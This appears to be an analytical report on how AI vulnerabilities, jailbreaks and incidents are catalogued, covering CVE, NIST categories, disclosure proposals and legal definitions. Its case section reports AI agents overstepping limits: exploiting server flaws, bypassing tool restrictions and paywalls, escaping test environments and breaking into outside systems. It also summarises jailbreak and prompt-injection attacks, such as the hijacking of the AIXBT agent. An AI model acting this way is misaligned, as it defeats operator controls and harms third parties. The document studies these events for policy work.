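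Most of the companies that discuss AI flaws want reports of extraction and adversarial examples, two kinds of attack that NVIDIA considers normal model behaviour. These positions are compatible, because a company can accept a report, and even pay for it, without assigning a CVE. As a result, much of what companies learn about their models may never reach a public list.

Few AI flaws have reached the CVE list so far. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025, with one agent proposing a label and another criticising it. About 1.57% were relevant to AI. Traditional faults in software that AI systems depend on made up 1.05% of the total, and attacks on AI itself made up 0.52%, or roughly 670 records. Records of such attacks have been more common since 2024.

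If the agents wrongly labelled just one ordinary record in 200 as an attack on AI, those errors would account for nearly the whole 0.52%. The figure also doesn't measure how common such flaws are, since CNAs may have turned reports away and many people never file one. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now tells federal agencies that the CVE list is not comprehensive and that they should fix vulnerabilities it omits, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

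### Proposals for recording model flaws

Bieringer and colleagues agree with NVIDIA that most attacks work on nearly any model, but unlike NVIDIA, they conclude that AI security needs its own reporting system and that attempts to adapt the existing ones are "doomed to fail".

One of their reasons is that nobody may be able to fix the flaw. Defences for large models are immature, and attackers often find inputs that a new defence doesn't cover, so an embargo has no natural end. Attribution is also difficult. Investigators can often trace a software fault to a particular piece of code, but a model may misbehave because of bad data, reused weights or tampered training code, and it may be impossible to prove which.

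Confidentiality also makes disclosure harder. Outsiders can usually inspect the relevant part of a vulnerable program, but companies keep their models and data secret, so nobody else can reproduce the failure. Bieringer and colleagues suggest demonstrating the same mechanism on a public model instead. If a certain string makes a company's model repeat private training data, the company could show that the string has this effect on an open model, and other developers could then test their own. This only works if the company has correctly identified the cause, which the same paper describes as hard and sometimes impossible.

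One proposal is to disclose flaws through "disclosure datasets". Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers could harden the next version of their systems against many attacks at once. Most of the weaknesses are already known, so the aim is to learn which ones attackers exploit. An independent third party would oversee reporting and advise the affected organisations.

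Reporting flaws in batches suits the way developers retrain models. But a collection of working attacks is also valuable to attackers, so someone would have to decide who may see it. People who depend on a vulnerable system might also have to wait for the next batch to hear about a flaw they could have avoided by switching off a feature. "Doomed to fail" seems too strong, given how well the existing process handled GPT Academic.

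RAND, an American research organisation, would keep more of the existing system. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identified 31 classes of vulnerability across the parts of a generative AI system, from training data to user interface. They found the greatest overall risk in training data. Many of the vulnerabilities can be only partly patched because they come from how models learn rather than from a coding error, and some can persist from one version of a model to the next. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend managing these as structural risks, with monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

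They also note that some traditional computer systems have architectural weaknesses that are hard to eliminate, so AI is less of an exception than NVIDIA's word "fixable" suggests. The report calls for criteria for cataloguing AI vulnerabilities and fitting them into existing frameworks. In CVE and CWE terms, though, its 31 classes are weaknesses rather than vulnerabilities. Adding them to a list like CWE would be fairly easy, but someone would still have to decide when an instance of one in a particular model deserves its own identifier.

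Longpre and colleagues try to get reports to the right people without settling that question. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, some of whom tried the new form on real flaws they had found. Researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw. The 12 forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Someone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models had to notify each company separately.

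Longpre and colleagues propose FLARE-AI, a single form for reporting any kind of AI flaw. The reporter first answers a few questions to classify the problem, and the form then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. The reporter can download the result or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, but most existing forms don't have separate fields for these details.

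This looks like the most practical of the proposals, because someone reporting a flaw can use it before the definitions are agreed. However, it can't make a company respond, and it is of limited help when a company has no channel for receiving reports. Sending the same report to five organisations also doesn't give them a common number for the flaw unless one of them assigns it.

### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

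Any plan to add model flaws to CVE must account for the strain the programme is already under, mostly from the number of flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. These flaws, such as a missing permission check in a web server, are conventional vulnerabilities that clearly qualify for CVEs. The list grew by 48,171 CVEs in 2025. In April 2026 Jerry Gamblin, an engineer who tracks it, counted 18,247 so far that year, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025, and forecast about 70,000 for the whole year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

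In July 2026 the programme held an online forum about this, for which more than 700 people registered. Some participants said they were receiving ten or more times as many reports as before, including many duplicates and false alarms. According to the forum notes (CVE Program, 2026), the main bottleneck is checking and sorting reports. These were volunteers describing their own workloads, so the figures are only a rough guide. In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Gamblin argued that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities and that only a small fraction of entries need urgent action. This is less reassuring for the people who have to check each report before it gets a name than for those who read the list.

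In the six-month pilot that lets frontier AI companies act as CNAs, participants must supply reproducible evidence, have humans validate the findings and check for duplicates. They may not assign identifiers for products whose suppliers are already CNAs. The CVE Program designed the pilot for flaws that the companies' tools discover, so it does not clarify the status of flaws in their models. One working group also has to divide its attention between the two subjects. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 29 October, the board sent the problem of low-quality reports, including AI-assisted ones, to the group that was drafting the playbook.

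Reports about models would probably take longer to check than most, because a model may fail on one attempt and not the next, and the supplier may replace it before anyone investigates. FLARE-AI could also add to the workload, because making reports easier to send makes it easier to send a bad one to several overworked teams.

Still, the strain is mainly a reason not to count every successful prompt as a separate vulnerability. AVID's scan of a single model produced 88 reports, and a determined tester could produce thousands. Under the existing CVE rules, a CNA that can't tell whether two problems can be fixed independently should give them one identifier. A CNA could therefore assign one identifier to a reproducible behaviour in a named release of a model and attach the prompts as evidence. Model flaws might then add hundreds of entries a year to a list that now grows by tens of thousands.

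## Is an attack or a jailbreak an incident, a vulnerability or both?

Even if the CVE Program accepted a reproducible jailbreak as a vulnerability, somebody would still have to decide how to record its use. NIST took up this question at a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The invitation described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk", and two NIST staff members proposed handling these roles separately.

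### NIST's two categories

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) has a category called "AI under attack", in which someone jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that it enables or creates, or of information stored on either. Its examples include prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning and break-ins to the cloud servers that run a model.

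The other category is "misuse or malfunction", with AI as the subject. It covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, except for attacks on the system's own security. Examples of misuse include a model helping someone create a bioweapon and a state actor running cyber operations through many accounts with an AI provider. Malfunctions include hallucinations and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions.

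Under the two definitions, an attack counts before it does any damage, but misuse counts only once it has caused harm. Neither list of examples includes jailbreaks. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include training an uncensored version of a model by distillation (training on another model's outputs). If the original model is proprietary, this could also be listed as an attack, because it looks a lot like model theft, which they class as one.

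NIST plans a workstream for each category. One will update existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks on AI. The other will produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety.

This division suits response teams, who already know how to handle a break-in, but some cases fall in between. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that AI can be the target of an attack, but can also deceive people for the attacker or carry out a whole campaign. An AI that writes better phishing emails falls outside the working definition of an attack on AI. The company that receives the emails still has a security problem, and Nelson asks what guidance its response team would need.

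NIST has published more since then, though none of it is a final set of definitions. In October, NIST and two other agencies defined a new kind of incident for AI agents, which appears in the last of the five cases below. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, announces a report on the workshop. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use where NIST wrote "AI" in May.) The bulletin keeps the split but adds "unintended actions" to misuse and malfunction. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

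### McGregor's rule

At the same workshop, McGregor gave a different rule, under which misuse is a security incident if a hosted model was not supposed to serve the request. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse the request.

The two approaches disagree about the state actor with many accounts. For Raunak and Cihon this is misuse, because the model is the attacker's tool and nobody has compromised it. Under McGregor's rule it is a security incident for the provider, assuming the provider forbids such operations. The difference matters most if the provider catches the campaign before it does damage, because McGregor's rule would still cover the episode but the misuse category, which requires harm, would not. Any organisation whose network the state actor breaks into has a security incident under either approach.

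McGregor's view has some support in federal law. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) quotes the general federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which also covers violations of "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". Raunak and Cihon's definition, which they took from a CISA playbook, lacks this part. If they included it, a customer who broke a provider's terms might cause a security incident without affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability.

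Taken literally, though, that rule would cover far too much. A provider's terms may prohibit many things that it has never trained its model to refuse, and a security team can't do much about a customer who asked and got an answer. McGregor ties the rule to "the presence of guardrails", which suggests a narrower reading, in which someone has to get past a technical barrier. This reading seems better. Under it, the state actor's case would count if the actor opened new accounts to get around a ban, but not if it only asked ordinary coding questions that any customer might ask.

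### What each kind of record is good for

Defenders need to know how an attack worked. If an incident report records only that a criminal got malware from a chatbot, other developers can't tell whether their own models would fail in the same way, as they often might. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes hackers trying dozens of prompting strategies on models from several companies.

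The method is also the part that is dangerous to publish too early, and a database built from press reports has no procedure for coordinated disclosure. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities that companies share with each other. It treats incident reporting as a separate process, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a qualifying event. The Forum warns that information-sharing schemes should not trigger reporting duties by accident. Its members have an obvious interest in limiting those duties, but the worry is reasonable, because a company that had to file an official report on every jailbreak it shared with a competitor would probably share fewer of them.

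A security record helps more when someone can act on it. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 comments that companies and other groups sent to NIST. Some commenters cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and beat them more than 90% of the time, and several wanted at least one control outside the model that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If they are right, a record of a jailbreak is more useful for showing what the model should never have had permission to do than for blocking a particular wording.

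One argument for recording misuse as an incident is that much of it exploits no flaw. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with a tool from the company ElevenLabs. Hoffmann also found dozens of incidents in the AI Incident Database in which people used deepfake apps to make sexual images of someone without consent, overwhelmingly of women and girls. The apps worked as their developers intended. A list of vulnerabilities would not record the people pictured, nor would it show the surge in such incidents that Hoffmann describes after these apps became widely available.

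Developers can't remove most misuse the way they would fix a bug, because a guardrail that stops a model from writing phishing emails will probably stop it from writing some legitimate emails too.

When a single event involves both an incident and a vulnerability, neither record can replace the other. Hoffmann notes that people often attack an AI system to misuse it. Such an event may be evidence of a flaw, and the flaw may lead to many more events, so it makes sense to keep two records and link them. McGregor also favours many databases, run by different organisations for different purposes, all sharing their data. His rough tally includes 5 organisations connected with vulnerability databases, 23 in incident reporting and 7 that focus on AI or algorithmic incidents. Few use the same identifiers, so linking their records would take work.

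Linked records shouldn't cause double counting unless someone adds the number of flaws to the number of events. Ten frauds that rely on one jailbreak are ten incidents and one flaw. The number of entries in an incident database is already an imperfect count of events, because some entries cover several instances of harm, as Hoffmann points out, and others group repeat cases as variants. According to a note on *Incident 1003* in the AI Incident Database, people can submit a variant even if nobody has reported it elsewhere.

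The number of jailbreaks is a harder problem. McGregor describes misuse as "approaching an infinity", and no editor could write up every case. He suggests tracking trends instead, as road safety researchers do when they find that self-driving cars are becoming more common while the harm per mile is falling. For jailbreaks, developers could record each reproducible behaviour once, keep individual attempts in their own logs and publish how often attempts succeed. Incident databases would record the cases that led to harm or came close. This relies on developers publishing honest figures, and McGregor says estimating current levels is possible but "super hard".

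### Five cases

| Case | Record a flaw? | Record an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A tester finds a jailbreak | Yes, if others can reproduce it | No |
| Someone uses a jailbreak to do harm | Yes, once the method is known | Yes |
| Someone makes a harmful deepfake with an unrestricted open model | No | Yes |
| A thief takes cryptocurrency through the AIXBT agent | Yes, in the dashboard and perhaps in the agent's permissions | Yes |
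| An agent exceeds its authority without an attacker | Yes, if it exploited a fault or a control failed | Yes, though a harm database may not accept it |

Suppose a tester gets a hosted chatbot to give forbidden advice and tells the developer. McGregor's rule, read literally, makes this a security incident, and so does Bieringer and colleagues' definition, which includes staged attacks. But nobody was harmed, and all the useful information is about the model. A flaw report, perhaps sent through FLARE-AI, seems enough, even though OpenAI would not assign a CVE to such a jailbreak. The AI Incident Database's rules would class it as an issue rather than an incident, but its editors have been less strict in practice. Hoffmann found that most of the attacks on AI in the database took place in experiments and did no real harm. In one, researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's driver assistance could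 send a car into oncoming traffic.

If a fraudster uses the same jailbreak to write messages for a bank scam and people lose their savings, editors also have an incident to record. They can log it straight away, even if nobody yet knows how the fraudster got the text. Once investigators work out the method, they can link the incident to the flaw. A later fix would change the flaw's status, but the losses would stay on record. Editors might still object that the fraudster could have written the messages without AI. Hoffmann's framework requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, which may be hard to prove in this case.

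A deepfake made with an unrestricted open model belongs in an incident database. There is no safeguard to bypass and no provider to refuse the request, so McGregor's rule doesn't apply and there would be nothing to fix in response to a vulnerability report. Hoffmann would call the deepfake misuse if the model was built for general purposes and "harm by design" if its developer meant it for such images, though outsiders often can't tell which model someone used. If the deepfake fools another system, that system would need its own flaw record. For example, fraudsters in China allegedly used face-swapping to get past facial recognition, which the OECD site's post on safety and security lists as a security incident.

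AIXBT was a cryptocurrency bot that commented on markets and could move funds. On 18 March 2025 someone reportedly got into its dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts, and the agent transferred out 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. The AI Incident Database's automatic classifier filed this under security attacks. The entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), gives the financial loss as the reason for the label "AI incident" and describes the event as "a malfunction or misuse". That description would put the event in one half of NIST's split, but the other half fits better because an attacker had taken control of the agent.

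People also disagreed about what had failed. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the bot's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money, and put the loss at only 30 ether. A person connected with the project denied that anyone had tricked the agent and blamed unauthorised access to the infrastructure. If so, the main flaw was in the dashboard's security, and a model that resisted manipulation better might not have prevented the loss. But an agent that will transfer $100,000 because of two queued prompts arguably has too much freedom, whoever wrote them. A good incident record would include both explanations and name the source of each.

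The fifth case has no attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes four kinds of action by the company's model Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool

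Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified each agency.

Wallsten and Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal information security law and NIST's response guidelines don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The difficulty is probably the phrase "without lawful authority" in the federal definition of an incident, because an agent may be authorised to use a system and still do something there that nobody wanted. The definition also includes policy violations, which would cover some of these cases, so the gap may be narrower than the companies suggest.

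The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA introduces a new term, the "SI control incident". An agent causes one when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The actions don't have to harm outsiders, and near misses have a separate category. The agencies count an action as instructed if the agent was following a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, so someone has to rule out an attacker before using the term.

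A control incident can also be an ordinary security incident for somebody else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The organisations had clearly suffered a break-in, but it is less clear whether Anthropic had a control incident, because the tests were of hacking ability and the operator presumably wanted the model to hack something.

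A database that depends on press reports may never record such cases unless the developer looks for them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company started its search after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment through an unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents but missed the fourth, and it later widened the search to 481 million. In the October report, it followed usual security practice by withholding the affected organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems.

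### How many records the choice affects

Most of the disputed cases are misuse. In a 2026 count of 988 classified incidents, the AI Incident Database listed 283 under malicious actors and misuse and 76 under privacy and security. If every misuse case were counted as a security incident, security's share would rise from 8% to 36%. McGregor's rule would reclassify fewer cases, because it excludes those involving open models and, on the narrower reading, anything that no guardrail was meant to stop.

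Fraud and targeted manipulation account for 193 of the misuse incidents, and disinformation and surveillance for another 84. Only the remaining six fall under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the kind of misuse closest to NIST's focus on national security. This low count doesn't show that such misuse is rare. As Hoffmann says, the database depends on journalists and is skewed towards whatever attracts attention, and a state actor's campaign may stay secret.

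An older figure seems to suggest the opposite. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021 were unintentional. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. By contrast, the AI Incident Database labels 42% of its incidents (416 of 988) as intentional.

These figures measure different things. In-Q-Tel's examples of intentional incidents are all attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning and model extraction, while the database's label also covers scams, deepfakes and harm that developers intended. The In-Q-Tel sample also ends before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it misses most of the recent growth in generative AI. The database's 8% for privacy and security is a somewhat fairer comparison for In-Q-Tel's 5%, though it includes accidental leaks of personal data and omits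 attacks classified under other labels, perhaps because a jailbreak was used for fraud and labelled as fraud. The share of attacks may therefore have changed much less than the jump from 5% to 42% suggests.

### Legal definitions

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. An attack counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of these results.

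California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, defines "critical safety incidents" by both harm and cause. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts whatever the cause. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts even if no harm results, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under this definition, neither the theft of a model's weights that hurt nobody nor a tester's discovery of a jailbreak would trigger a report.
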